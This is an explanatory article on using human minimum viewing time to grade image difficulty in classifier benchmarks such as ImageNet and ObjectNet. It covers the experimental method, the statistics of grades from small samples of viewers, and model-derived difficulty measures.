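# Human recognition speed as a robustness test for image classifiers

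## How recognition speed is measured in people

Human recognition speed is the time a person needs to identify what a picture shows. This time varies a good deal between pictures. A person can recognize a chair facing the camera at a glance but may need seconds to recognize one lying on its back in a dim room. Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that label photographs with words such as "chair" or "teapot", use this variation to grade the difficulty of their test images and to compare people with machines fairly. They also use it to check whether classifiers with high scores correctly label the images that people are slow to recognize.

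A classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. To score it, developers run it on a separate set of labelled photographs and calculate the share it gets right. A test set that many groups use is called a benchmark. The standard benchmark for object recognition is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 images for testing.

A classifier's accuracy score holds for images like those in the test set. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) point out in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* that a classifier with 90% accuracy on an ImageNet class may not reach 90% for that class in someone's home or in the frames of a film. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a classifier is given and those it learned from. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under such a shift.

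ImageNet's photographs are biased because people put them online for others to see. Its chairs mostly stand upright in rooms where chairs belong, and a classifier can score well by relying on that. To remove such regularities, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the room, camera angle and object rotation chosen at random. The test set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On the shared classes, the performance of six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 dropped 40–45% from its ImageNet level. A model's robustness gap is the difference between its accuracy on ImageNet images and on ObjectNet images of the same classes. Models that learn from images and text together, such as CLIP, have since done much better on shifted images.

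Other test sets shift the images differently, for instance with digital corruptions or with photographs chosen because models fail on them. Mayo and colleagues object that none of these test sets had a measure of how hard the images are in themselves. A classifier might fail on a photograph because it is unlike the training data, or because anyone would struggle to recognize it. Measuring people's recognition speed is one way to distinguish these causes.

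### One trial

In each trial of Mayo and colleagues' experiment, a small cross appears in the middle of the screen for 500 ms to draw the person's eyes there. A photograph replaces it for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds as a control. A meaningless pattern then covers the same spot for 500 ms, followed by a grid of 50 object names in shuffled order. The person clicks on one name, guessing if unsure, with no time limit.

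An ordinary screen redraws itself 60 times a second, so the shortest exposure it can show is one frame, or about 17 ms. People take about 250 ms to start moving their eyes to a new spot, so the brief exposures allow only one fixation. Slow home monitors add some error because they fade the picture in and out, leaving it visible for about twice the intended 17 ms. This is probably why accuracy at that setting was twice as high online as on a fast laboratory screen.

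The pattern after the photograph is a backward mask. It is there to interrupt the trace of the photograph that remains in the visual system after the photograph leaves the screen. *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation* cites an estimate that leaving out the mask is equivalent to about 100 ms of extra exposure. A 20 ms flash is therefore a very different test with a mask than without one.

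Bacon-Macé, Macé and colleagues (2005), in *The time course of visual processing*, measured how the timing of the mask affects recognition. Sixteen people saw natural scenes, each for a single frame of 6.25 ms, and had to release a button if the scene contained an animal, as half of them did. Only the timing of the mask varied, from 6 to 106 ms after the scene appeared. With the mask at 6 ms, people were right 51.9% of the time, no better than chance. Delaying the mask to 44 ms gave them about 40 ms more of undisturbed processing and raised accuracy to 85.6%. At 106 ms accuracy was 91.4%, close to the 93% from an earlier experiment with 20 ms flashes and no mask. In the trial of Mayo and colleagues, the mask follows the photograph immediately, so the exposure duration equals the time before the mask.

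In a go/no-go task, people release a button for "yes" and hold it for "no". The weakness of this task is that people who see nothing mostly keep holding the button, which counts as "no". With the mask at 6 ms, people released the button on 22.3% of trials, hardly more than the 19.6% when no picture appeared. A forced choice from a list makes everyone answer, and the experimenter can calculate how often guesses succeed, which is one time in *n* with *n* options.

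That chance level affects how to interpret a given accuracy. Suppose a share *k* of people recognize the image and everyone else picks one of the *n* names at random. Accuracy is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, so *k* = (*p* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*). The last column gives *k* for an image that half of the people label correctly.

| Options | Correct by guessing | Share who recognized the image, if 50% answer correctly |
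|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 47% |
| 50 | 2% | 49% |

A 50% score is no better than chance when viewers choose between two names, but with fifty names chance is only 2%, so nearly all of that score reflects recognition. The formula that corrects for guessing slightly overestimates recognition, because someone who saw only a round metallic shape can rule out most of the fifty names and guess among the rest. Mayo and colleagues treat even one correct answer as a sign that something was recognizable, but they had seven viewers for each image at each exposure. Even with a 2% chance of guessing correctly, seven people guessing blindly would produce at least one correct answer about 13% of the time.

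### Three measures that go by the name of speed

In the trial above, the experimenter limits how long the image is shown and does not time the answer. Plotting accuracy against exposure duration gives the minimum viewing time, which is the shortest tested exposure at which most people classify the image correctly.

Reaction time is the time from the appearance of the image to the person's response, and the person decides when to respond. In a deadline experiment, the experimenter sets a time limit, such as half a second, and measures how accurately people respond within it. Testing several deadlines shows the speed-accuracy tradeoff, which is the rise in accuracy as people get more time.

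The same image can count as quick on one measure and slow on another. In an invented example, people see a photograph of a colander upside down on a bed. After a masked exposure of 50 ms, 70% of them pick "colander" from the fifty names, so the image counts as quick. But they take 2.5 seconds to click, a second longer than for an upright colander, because they waver between "colander", "bowl" and "helmet", so the image is slow by reaction time. If they must call out the name within 600 ms, only 25% get it right, and a researcher who had only the deadline data would conclude that most people cannot recognize the object. All three results would be sound, but they measure different things, so a comparison with a classifier depends on which one the researcher meant to measure.

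Reaction time has a further complication, which is that it includes choosing a response and making it. Hick's law describes the choosing. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces the data back to Merkel, who in 1885 had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the one that matched a numeral. Hick later found that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. In the form that *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives for recent work,

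*T* = *T*₀ + *a* log(*N*),

where *T* is the mean reaction time, *N* the number of options and *a* a constant. *T*₀ takes in everything that does not depend on *N*, including the delay of the senses and the movement of the hand. If each doubling of *N* cost 150 ms, going from 2 options to 50 would add about 0.7 seconds to every response, with no change in the pictures. Practice complicates matters again. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites work in which well-practised people responded equally fast however many options they had. Reaction times from a rehearsed two-key task and from a shuffled grid of fifty names are simply not on one scale.

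### Time to look and time to process

The time a person spends viewing a picture is different from the time the brain needs to process it. In *Time²*, Caplette and Gosselin (2026) distinguish stimulus time, during which the eye receives information from a picture, from processing time, during which the brain works on that information. They complain that researchers often confuse the two.

VanRullen (2011), in *Four common conceptual fallacies in mapping the time course of recognition*, uses a car factory to explain why the rate at which people can process images doesn't show how long recognition takes. A factory can finish one car a minute even though each car takes longer than a minute to build, because many cars are on the line at once. The visual system also processes several images at once. People can detect a face in a stream of up to 72 images a second, but detection must take longer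 than the 14 ms between images, because after 14 ms the signal is still in the retina.

VanRullen also rejects using differences in viewing time to infer differences in processing time. If one image needs 50 ms of exposure and another needs 100 ms, the second does not necessarily take 50 ms longer to process. Similarly, a computer program may fail at a task on a poor photograph taken with a very short shutter time but succeed on a better one, even though it runs for the same length of time on both. On this view, exposure duration measures how much information the visual system receives. Cauchoix and Crouzet (2013), in *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*, call what a masking experiment measures "visual uptake time".

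Bacon-Macé and colleagues compared the brain's electrical responses to scenes with and without animals. The two responses began to diverge at about 150 ms almost regardless of when the mask appeared, though an early mask made the difference between them smaller. Early masks did slow button presses, by up to 54 ms, presumably because people had less information and took longer to decide.

Viewing times can still be used to grade images by difficulty. An image with a long viewing time is hard in the sense that it takes more visual input before most people identify it correctly. Mayo and colleagues also take early recognition as a likely sign that an image demanded fewer mental resources, but viewing times alone cannot establish that.

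VanRullen considers it fairly safe to compare reaction times between conditions as long as the response movement stays the same, though the mean is a poor summary because a few very slow responses raise it. The fastest responses that are still more accurate than chance are more useful because they give an upper limit on how long processing took. A tighter limit requires recording from the brain.

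### Animals in 150 milliseconds

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 ms, without a mask, and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. Electrodes on the scalp recorded event-related potentials, the brain's average electrical response to an event. On trials where people had to withhold a response, a distinct negative signal developed over the front of the head roughly 150 ms after the photograph appeared. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual part of the task can be finished in less than 150 ms.

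Manual responses took much longer. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* (Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner, 2013) summarizes the behavioural results as about 92% correct at a median reaction time of 390 ms, and 97% at 570 ms. Even the faster median was about 240 ms later than the brain signal.

Zhu and colleagues report that Johnson and Olshausen disputed this reading of the signal. They attributed the early activity to simple visual differences between the animal pictures and the others, and argued that the signal of recognition itself appears at a variable time between 150 and 300 ms. VanRullen and Thorpe controlled for such differences by using each category as the target in one block of trials and as the distractor in another, so that differences between the pictures cancelled out. Brain signals differed between the categories after only 70–100 ms, which supports the objection about very early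 activity, but they differed between targets and distractors at 150 ms. The 150 ms figure is therefore fairly well supported for coarse questions such as whether a picture shows an animal. People take longer to make finer distinctions, such as telling dogs from other animals. Many of these experiments also used stock photographs with the animal sharp and central, although Zhu and colleagues obtained similar brain responses with a new image collection designed to avoid such cues.

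The 150 ms mattered because it leaves time for little more than one pass through the visual system. Signals from the eye travel through a series of brain areas, from cells that respond to edges to cells that respond to whole objects. Recognition in a single pass is called feedforward processing. In recurrent processing, later stages also send signals back to earlier ones, or a stage repeats its work, so that a first guess can be checked against the detail in the picture and revised.

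Artificial networks can be feedforward or recurrent. A feedforward network passes an image through its layers once, so it does the same amount of computation for the upright chair as for the toppled one, while a recurrent network can keep processing the toppled one for longer. However, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) observe in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* that a feedforward network can in principle approximate inferences that usually call for recurrent computation. They suspect that the brain uses some hybrid that nobody has yet worked out.

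Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, tried to leave no time for recurrence. They showed people rapid sequences of six or twelve photographs, each for 13 to 80 ms and each masking the one before. People learned the name of a target, such as "smiling couple", either just before or just after the sequence, and reported whether they had seen it. Detection got worse at shorter exposures but stayed above chance even at 13 ms. When the name came afterwards, according to *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection*, people detected about 60% of targets at 13 ms and 73% at 80 ms, and correctly reported no target on 75% of the trials without one. A signal needs an estimated 50 ms or more to travel up through several visual areas and back, so detection should have fallen to chance at the shorter exposures if recognition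 depended on that loop.

The dispute over the 13 ms result is mostly about the masks. A photograph with a wide stretch of plain sky is a weak mask, because the part of the target it covers with sky may stay visible to the brain after the 13 ms exposure ends. With masks of densely packed coloured lines, people's detection falls to chance at 13 ms and 27 ms, and recovers by 53 ms. This removes the best evidence for recognition from a 13 ms exposure, but it does not show that recognition needs feedback, because a purely feedforward system might also need about 50 ms of input. It is harder to establish whether any mask stops the feedback without also disrupting the first feedforward pass.

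## Minimum viewing time: definition and experiment

Mayo and colleagues used masked exposures to grade individual photographs by difficulty. A photograph's grade is its minimum viewing time (MVT). They tested 5,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, and published the answers along with code for running the same test on other pictures.

### Choosing and cropping the photographs

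The photographs cover 50 of the classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, all familiar objects such as bananas, hair dryers, padlocks and umbrellas. The researchers picked the classes by hand so that people would rarely confuse one with another. A wrong click therefore probably means that the person did not recognize the object. If the list had included many similar classes, such as "cup" and "mug", the same photographs would have appeared harder to recognize.

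The researchers used all 50 photographs of each class in ImageNet's test set. They also drew 50 per class at random from the ObjectNet photographs in which the object was centred and clear after cropping.

The researchers cropped each photograph by starting with a tight box around the object and lengthening the box's shorter sides to make a square. Where the square extended past the edge of the photograph, they filled it with black. They then resized the square to 224 by 224 pixels. They cropped because an object near the edge of a full photograph would fall in peripheral vision during a single fixation, so its viewing time would partly reflect its position.

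Cropping also makes the task easier than everyday recognition, because the viewer doesn't have to search for the object or separate it from much clutter. A safety pin on a crowded workbench might take someone several seconds to find but need only a brief viewing once cropped. Mayo and colleagues accept this limit because they wanted to measure how hard an object is to recognize, not how hard it is to find. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) asked people to name objects freely, both in full scenes and with the object isolated in a box. Isolating the object improved performance for people and for classifiers. Minimum viewing times are therefore likely to be shorter for cropped photographs than for full ones.

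### Running the trials

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks from home. Because their screens differed, each worker first completed two calibration steps. They held a credit card against the screen and resized a picture of a card to match, which gave the size of the screen's pixels. A test of the blind spot, the small area where each eye sees nothing, then gave their distance from the screen. The program used both figures to show every photograph 8 degrees wide, which is about 8 cm at a distance of 57 cm.

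Each session had 50 photographs, one from each class, with 25 from each dataset. The program spread them evenly over the six exposures and shuffled their order. Workers read the list of 50 class names before starting. An attentive worker could notice that no class appeared twice and rule out names already used, so guesses late in a session may be right slightly more often than the 2% expected by chance.

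Workers could do several sessions, but the program was meant to stop anyone from seeing the same photograph twice, even at a different exposure. So the seven people who saw a photograph for 50 ms were different from the seven who saw it for 100 ms. Each photograph received 42 answers, seven at each of six exposures.

The mask was a scrambled version of the photograph it followed. The researchers made it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into wave patterns of different widths and directions. Each pattern has a strength and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. They kept the strengths, added a random number to each phase and recombined the patterns into a picture. This is meant to preserve the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail while making the object unrecognizable.

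Anyone rerunning the experiment should check the units in this step. The published procedure draws the random numbers between 0 and 1, which scrambles the phases completely only if 1 means a full turn. Software usually gives phase in radians, where a full turn is about 6.28, and adding at most 1 radian would leave the object visible in its own mask.

2,647 workers gave 210,000 answers. The researchers then removed 229 photographs because they had wrong labels or bad crops, because nobody could have recognized them, or because the same worker had seen them twice. That left 200,382 answers on 4,771 photographs, 2,356 from ImageNet and 2,415 from ObjectNet. Removing mislabelled photographs is sensible, but removing unrecognizable ones also excludes some of the hardest photographs from the difficulty scale.

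### Two scores from 42 answers

An exposure is long enough for a photograph if at least four of its seven viewers choose the right name. The minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure that passes this test, provided that every longer exposure passes too.

This definition does not cover a photograph that passes at 50 ms, fails at 100 ms and passes again at 150 ms. Such reversals were apparently rare, but anyone rerunning the experiment would need a rule for them, and another for photographs that fail even at 10 seconds.

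The second measure, the difficulty score, is the number of wrong answers out of 42. It runs from 0, when everyone was right at every exposure, to 42, when nobody was ever right. The table shows how to calculate both measures for an invented photograph of a hair dryer lying on its side.

| Exposure | Correct answers out of 7 | Majority correct? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 0 | No | 7 |
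| 50 ms | 2 | No | 5 |
| 100 ms | 3 | No | 4 |
| 150 ms | 5 | Yes | 2 |
| 250 ms | 6 | Yes | 1 |
| 10 s | 7 | Yes | 0 |

The hair dryer's minimum viewing time is 150 ms and its difficulty score is 19. If one more person had chosen "hair dryer" at 100 ms, the minimum viewing time would have dropped to 100 ms, but the difficulty score would have dropped only to 18.

Both measures depend on which exposures the researchers chose. They tested nothing between 250 ms and 10 seconds, so a minimum viewing time of 10 seconds means only that 250 ms was too short. A photograph that people recognize after 300 ms gets the same grade as one that takes eight seconds. Mayo and colleagues describe hard images as ones that need seconds of viewing, but their data cannot show how many images in the slowest group need that long. People can also move their eyes during the 10 seconds.

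The difficulty score mostly reflects brief glimpses, because five of the six exposures last 250 ms or less. A photograph that everyone recognizes at the longest exposure but nobody recognizes at the other five scores 35 out of 42.

### How far to trust a grade from seven viewers

Seven people are a small sample. Suppose a share *p* of all people would recognize a photograph at some exposure. The probability that at least four of seven viewers do so is

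*P* = Σ C(7, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)⁷⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 4, 5, 6, 7,

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from seven. If 60% of people recognize the photograph, it ought to pass the majority test, but it does so with a probability of only 0.71. The table gives the same calculation for other shares and other numbers of viewers.

| Share of people who recognize the image | Passes with 3 viewers | Passes with 7 viewers | Passes with 25 viewers |
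|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.97 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

To end up in the correct group, a photograph has to fail at every exposure that is too short and pass at the right one, so the errors add up. For example, a photograph that 10% of people recognize at 17 ms, 40% at 50 ms, 60% at 100 ms and more at longer exposures has a true minimum viewing time of 100 ms. It has about a 50% chance (0.997 × 0.71 × 0.71) of failing at 17 and 50 ms and then passing at 100 ms. It passes too early 29% of the time, almost always at 50 ms, and otherwise ends up in a later group. A photograph like this would need about 65 viewers to pass the 100 ms test 95% of the time.

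The difficulty score is steadier because it uses all 42 answers. If 75%, 85% and 95% of people recognize the same photograph at the three longer exposures, it will average about 16 wrong answers, and the count will typically vary by two or three between sets of viewers. A difference of three wrong answers between two photographs is therefore still weak evidence that one is harder.

These errors matter much less for large groups of photographs. Misgrading mostly moves photographs into neighbouring groups, which tends to make the groups look more alike than they are. Merging groups also helps. In one analysis, Mayo and colleagues use only three groups: 17–50 ms, 100–250 ms and 10 seconds.

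Another option is to fit a smooth curve to accuracy at all exposures and find where it crosses 50%. *Actions at a glance* does this for people's free descriptions of briefly shown scenes, pooled over many pictures. People reached 50% at 68 ms for objects, 61 ms for actions and 84 ms for the type of scene. A curve can give a threshold between two tested exposures, such as 68 ms, whereas the majority rule can only give a tested exposure, such as 100 ms. With seven answers per exposure, though, a curve fitted to a single photograph's data would be uncertain.

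### The laboratory check

Home computers and distracted workers could have distorted the results, so Mayo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory. Twelve people each saw the same 200 photographs once, on a fast gaming monitor with an experimenter in the room. The researchers filmed the screen at 200 frames a second to check how long the photographs stayed up. They used four of the exposure times, including the shortest and the longest, and three people saw each photograph at each exposure time.

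At the exposures in between, laboratory and online accuracy did not differ significantly. Slow home monitors probably caused the large gap at 17 ms, so some photographs with a minimum viewing time of 17 ms may need 30 ms or more. The laboratory's 17 ms is also approximate, because a monitor that redraws 144 times a second can show a picture for 14 or 21 ms, but not for exactly 17.

People can still recognize many pictures shown for 17 ms on laboratory equipment. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, eight observers chose among eight names and were right 40% of the time at 17 ms, which is about 31% recognition after correcting for guesses. At 267 ms, they were right on about 95% of undistorted pictures.

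At 10 seconds the laboratory participants were almost always right, about 10 percentage points better than the online workers. Mayo and colleagues attribute the gap to distraction at home. If online workers miss one picture in ten whatever its difficulty, inattention alone adds as many as four wrong answers to a photograph's difficulty score. The online figures would then also understate how well people can do when given more time. Some photographs may be in the 10-second group because a couple of their seven viewers looked away during the 250 ms presentation.

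The laboratory check supports the average accuracy at each exposure. It provides much less evidence about the grades of individual photographs, because a majority of three viewers is even less reliable than a majority of seven.

### How hard the test sets are

Most photographs in both ImageNet and ObjectNet have low difficulty scores, and few have high ones. The two distributions look very similar, even though ObjectNet randomizes its scenes. Mayo and colleagues calculate that slightly under 90% of measured performance on these datasets comes from images that are easy for people. This share depends on the cutoff between easy and hard, since the scores are continuous.

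A skew like this can hide large differences between classifiers. Suppose 90 of every 100 test photographs are easy, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Its overall score is 90.5%. A second classifier that does equally well on the easy photographs but gets every hard one right scores 95.5%. Most readers of a results table would take those five points for a modest improvement.

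One likely cause of the skew is how researchers build datasets. They often ask several people to label each photograph quickly and keep it only if the labels agree. As Mayo and colleagues point out, this tends to remove hard photographs, because people disagree about them or give up.

The similarity between ImageNet and ObjectNet deserves some caution because the researchers kept only ObjectNet photographs with a clear, centred object but did not filter ImageNet in this way. Cropping then removed much of the unusual background that ObjectNet's creators had arranged.

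Even after that, ObjectNet seems to be slightly harder. One can work out the size of each viewing-time group from the paper's tables of model accuracy, because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of photographs. The figures fit 160 ImageNet and 117 ObjectNet photographs in the 17 ms group, and 249 ImageNet and 345 ObjectNet photographs in the 10-second group. ObjectNet thus has fewer of the images that people recognize fastest and more of those that take them longest, though the difference is small compared with the drop in accuracy that ObjectNet caused in early classifiers.

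The results also cover only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and difficulty varied considerably even among those. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, for example, and people who do not know the breeds will not name them correctly, however long they look at the image.

How many hard images a test set should have depends partly on what it is meant to measure. In *Image recognition accuracy* (Gordon, 2023), an MIT news article, Mayo says that the skew toward easy images has inflated measures of model performance. That is true if the measures are meant to cover the full range of what people can recognize. But if most of what a camera sees in ordinary use is easy, a test set with few hard images may predict average accuracy quite well. The experiment did not measure how often hard views occur in daily life. The case for adding hard images is strongest where a rare mistake could do serious harm,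 and Mayo and colleagues give medicine and self-driving vehicles as examples.

### Extending the test to other datasets

Mayo and colleagues also ran a pilot on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. They chose 732 photographs from a subset that people had viewed in a brain scanner, so that others could later compare viewing times with brain activity. Each photograph contained objects from only one of 41 classes, and participants picked from the 41 class names.

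On the first 340 photographs, accuracy at each exposure was almost the same as for ImageNet, and the difficulty scores were skewed towards easy images at least as strongly. The researchers expected this because both collections draw on photographs from the web. The pilot also used the square crops from the brain-scanning study instead of cropping tightly around each object, so the skew does not seem to depend on tight crops. However, the sample is small, and the rule of one listed class per photograph excludes scenes where people would have to decide which object the question is about.

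An earlier workshop paper, *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022), reported on roughly 140,000 answers and found similar difficulty in ImageNet and ObjectNet. It also estimated viewing times for many other common datasets from quantities computed inside classifiers, and found that those datasets were mostly easy too. These estimates are weaker evidence than tests on people, because in the 2023 experiment three such quantities together put photographs into the right one of three difficulty groups only 47.7% of the time.

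Testing people on a sample of photographs is fairly cheap. The researchers spent about $15,000 on participants, or roughly 7 cents an answer and $3 a photograph. They recommend testing a few hundred photographs from a new dataset, and at their rates 300 would cost about $900. Their software prepares the pictures, runs the experiment on Mechanical Turk and analyses the answers.

Seven viewers per exposure are enough to estimate a dataset's average difficulty, because errors on individual photographs largely cancel out. Dependable grades for each photograph require more viewers. Grading the same 300 photographs with 25 viewers per exposure would cost about $3,200. Grading all 50,000 of ImageNet's test images with seven would cost about $150,000. In an early thesis on the metric, *Measuring image difficulty under limited presentation time*, Lin (2022) proposed estimating difficulty from models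 because human answers can be costly to collect.

### Later use of the data

Pentsos, Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos (2023), in *Dynamic Image Difficulty-Aware DNN Pruning*, used the published answers to save computation on small devices. They wanted a program that could judge how hard a photograph is and use a smaller version of a network for the easy ones. For each photograph they calculated

*D* = (*c*/*n*) × (1 − (*t* − *t*ₘᵢₙ)/(*t*ₘₐₓ − *t*ₘᵢₙ)),

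where *c* is the number of correct answers, *n* the number of viewers and *t* the average time people took to respond. The shortest and longest average times in the dataset are *t*ₘᵢₙ and *t*ₘₐₓ. A value near 1 means an easy photograph. If 30 of 42 people are right after an average of 3 seconds, and the averages range from 1.5 to 9 seconds, then *D* is 0.71 × 0.8, or 0.57.

This formula combines accuracy with reaction time, not minimum viewing time. Reaction time includes the time spent choosing a name. It gives some information about difficulty, since Mayo and colleagues found that quick answers were more often right. But workers had no time limit, and a single person who left the computer for 20 minutes would add almost 29 seconds to a photograph's average. If that photograph set *t*ₘₐₓ, the time term would be close to 1 for nearly all the others and would hardly affect their ranking.

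Pentsos and colleagues trained their program on labels that weighted the human measure at 80% and the network's own success or failure on the photograph at 20%. The resulting system lost at most 1.85% in accuracy while doing less computation. This shows that the combined measure was useful for their purpose, but not how much the human answers contributed.

In *Characterizing Image Recognition Difficulty in Artificial and Biological Visual Processing* (2024), Jesse Cummings, a lead author of the original experiment, added a preliminary brain-imaging analysis of how people recognize difficult images.

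More recent work has mostly collected or generated new images and answers. Kul and Wills tested 25 people in a laboratory on 600 uncropped ObjectNet photographs from ten classes, seven of which are also among the fifty in the MVT experiment. Each photograph appeared once for 50 ms and once for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and people chose from ten names. They were right 86% of the time at 50 ms and 92% at 200 ms. This fits the finding that most ObjectNet photographs are quick images, although Kul and Wills had left out photographs with blurred or partly hidden objects. They did not retest the original grades, so each photograph's grade still depends on its first seven viewers at each exposure.

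Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, cite minimum viewing time as a measure of difficulty but chose not to use it because it grades a photograph without giving a reason, such as poor light or an object in the way. They had AI models write descriptions of easy, medium and hard views and generate 36,000 pictures from them, varying one attribute at a time. For instance, a picture of a dog is easy if the whole dog is visible and hard if a door hides most of it. This makes the reason for each grade clear, but the grades come from a language model's descriptions of easy and hard views, not from measurements of how long people need to recognize the pictures.

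## What makes an image slow to recognize

A photograph can have a long measured minimum viewing time because the object is partly hidden or turned at an odd angle, because the crop is blurred, or because a couple of viewers looked away. The viewing time alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. The images that are hard for people may also differ from those that are hard for models.

Some evidence suggests that people and models find different images difficult. According to Mayo and colleagues, ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet by measures computed from models, but people find the two about equally hard. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses 10,000 small pictures, each labeled by about 50 people, and compares those labels with the layer at which a network trained on similar pictures reached its answer. Some pictures were easy for people and typical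 of the training data, yet the network reached its answer only in its later layers. In two cases it mistook an aircraft's contrail for part of a bird or a branch.

### Three measures of difficulty for a model

Mayo and colleagues tested whether three quantities could predict people's viewing times. They computed all three from the same ResNet-50, a common feedforward network trained on ImageNet.

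The first is the consistency score, or c-score, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. It is the probability that a network labels an image correctly without having trained on it, averaged over training sets of different sizes:

*C*(*x*, *y*) = E[P(*f*(*x*; *D*) = *y*)].

Here *x* is the image, *y* its label, *D* a random training set that leaves out *x*, and *f*(*x*; *D*) the answer given by a network trained on *D*. An ordinary chair has a high score because even a small training set contains many chairs like it, while an iron throne has a low score because few chairs resemble it. Pictures that are mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as one of a fallen bottle, have the lowest scores.

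Calculating c-scores this way takes thousands of networks. Jiang and colleagues found that they could approximate the scores by recording how early a single network learns each image during training. On one collection of small pictures, the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9. Mayo and colleagues used this shortcut, training a network for 90 passes through the training data and testing it on the experiment's photographs after each pass. Each photograph's score was the share of tests in which the network labelled it correctly. A photograph that the network gets right from the 10th pass onward scores 81/90, or 0.90, and one that it gets right from the 60th scores 0.34. Jiang and colleagues had checked the shortcut on images in the training set, but the experiment's photographs were not in it.

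The second measure, prediction depth, comes from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021). They added a probe after each of several layers. A probe is a simple classifier that labels the image using only that layer's output. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which that probe and all later ones give the network's final answer, whether or not it is correct. If the probes answer "bowl", "helmet", "bowl" and then "colander" all the way to the end, the depth is four. Baldock and colleagues' probes labeled an image using the 30 most similar training images, while Mayo and colleagues trained a linear probe after each of the network's 16 blocks of layers. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that a similar layer measure tracks people's reaction times.

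The third measure is the smallest change to the pixels that changes the network's answer. Mayo and colleagues shifted every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, up or down depending on which direction increased the network's error:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*)),

where *J* is the error and θ stands for the network's weights. They tried larger and larger values of ε until the answer changed. A small ε means that the image is close to the boundary between two answers. The method worked for 2,815 of the 3,296 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, and the researchers left out the other 481. If those photographs resisted because they were far from any boundary, the analysis lacks some of the images that were easiest for the network.

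### How well the measures predict viewing times

On average, all three measures follow the expected trend. The network learns slow images later in training and reaches its final answer for them in later layers, and smaller perturbations change that answer. Mayo and colleagues show these trends in graphs but give no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to tell how strong they are.

The c-score and prediction depth predict viewing times only for photographs that the network labels correctly. For the c-score, this is partly a result of the shortcut. A photograph that the network gets wrong at the end of training was probably wrong after most earlier passes too, so nearly all such photographs score close to zero. Prediction depth is unreliable for these photographs because a network can settle early on a wrong answer. In Baldock and colleagues' experiments, the network labeled birds flying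 against a blue sky as airplanes. Such a misleading image has a low prediction depth even though it isn't easy. Developers often want to know whether people would also struggle with the images a classifier gets wrong, and neither measure can show this.

Mayo and colleagues then combined the three measures in a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which group an item belongs to. The groups were short (17 or 50 ms), medium (100 to 250 ms) and long (10 seconds). The regression put 47.7% of images in the right group. The paper's introduction, however, credits the three measures with about half of the variance in difficulty, which is a different quantity. The share of variance explained is

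*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²,

where *y*ᵢ is the difficulty of image *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ the predicted difficulty and *ȳ* the average. A method that gives every image the same prediction cannot score above zero on this measure, but it can still have high accuracy if one group is large.

The short group contains about 1,590 of 3,300 photographs, or 48%, based on group sizes worked out from the paper's tables of model accuracy. Always answering "short" would do as well on those photographs as the regression did, while explaining none of the variance. Mayo and colleagues call the regression's 47.7% above chance. This is right if they weighted the three groups equally, making chance 33%, but they do not say whether they did. With equal weighting, the result would show a modest relationship, but not that the measures explain half the variance.

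The same tables leave out about 1,470 of the 4,771 photographs, perhaps the ones that the definition of minimum viewing time does not cover.

Combining the measures probably added little because they overlap. Baldock and colleagues found that images with a low prediction depth were learned earlier, and that prediction depth correlated at −0.69 with an estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. A different kind of network might also predict viewing times better than a ResNet-50.

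### Images that all networks get right or wrong

Another way to define difficulty for models is to count how many of them fail on an image. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, did this for ImageNet's test images with eleven very different networks, including a recurrent one and an early version of CLIP. At least ten of the networks were right on 46.0% of the images, which the researchers call trivial, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, which they call impossible. Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much about how the networks differ. When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency between many pairs of networks fell close to zero.

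These categories depend on the networks. An image that all eleven misclassified in 2021 may be easy for a current model, but its minimum viewing time does not change when someone releases a better classifier.

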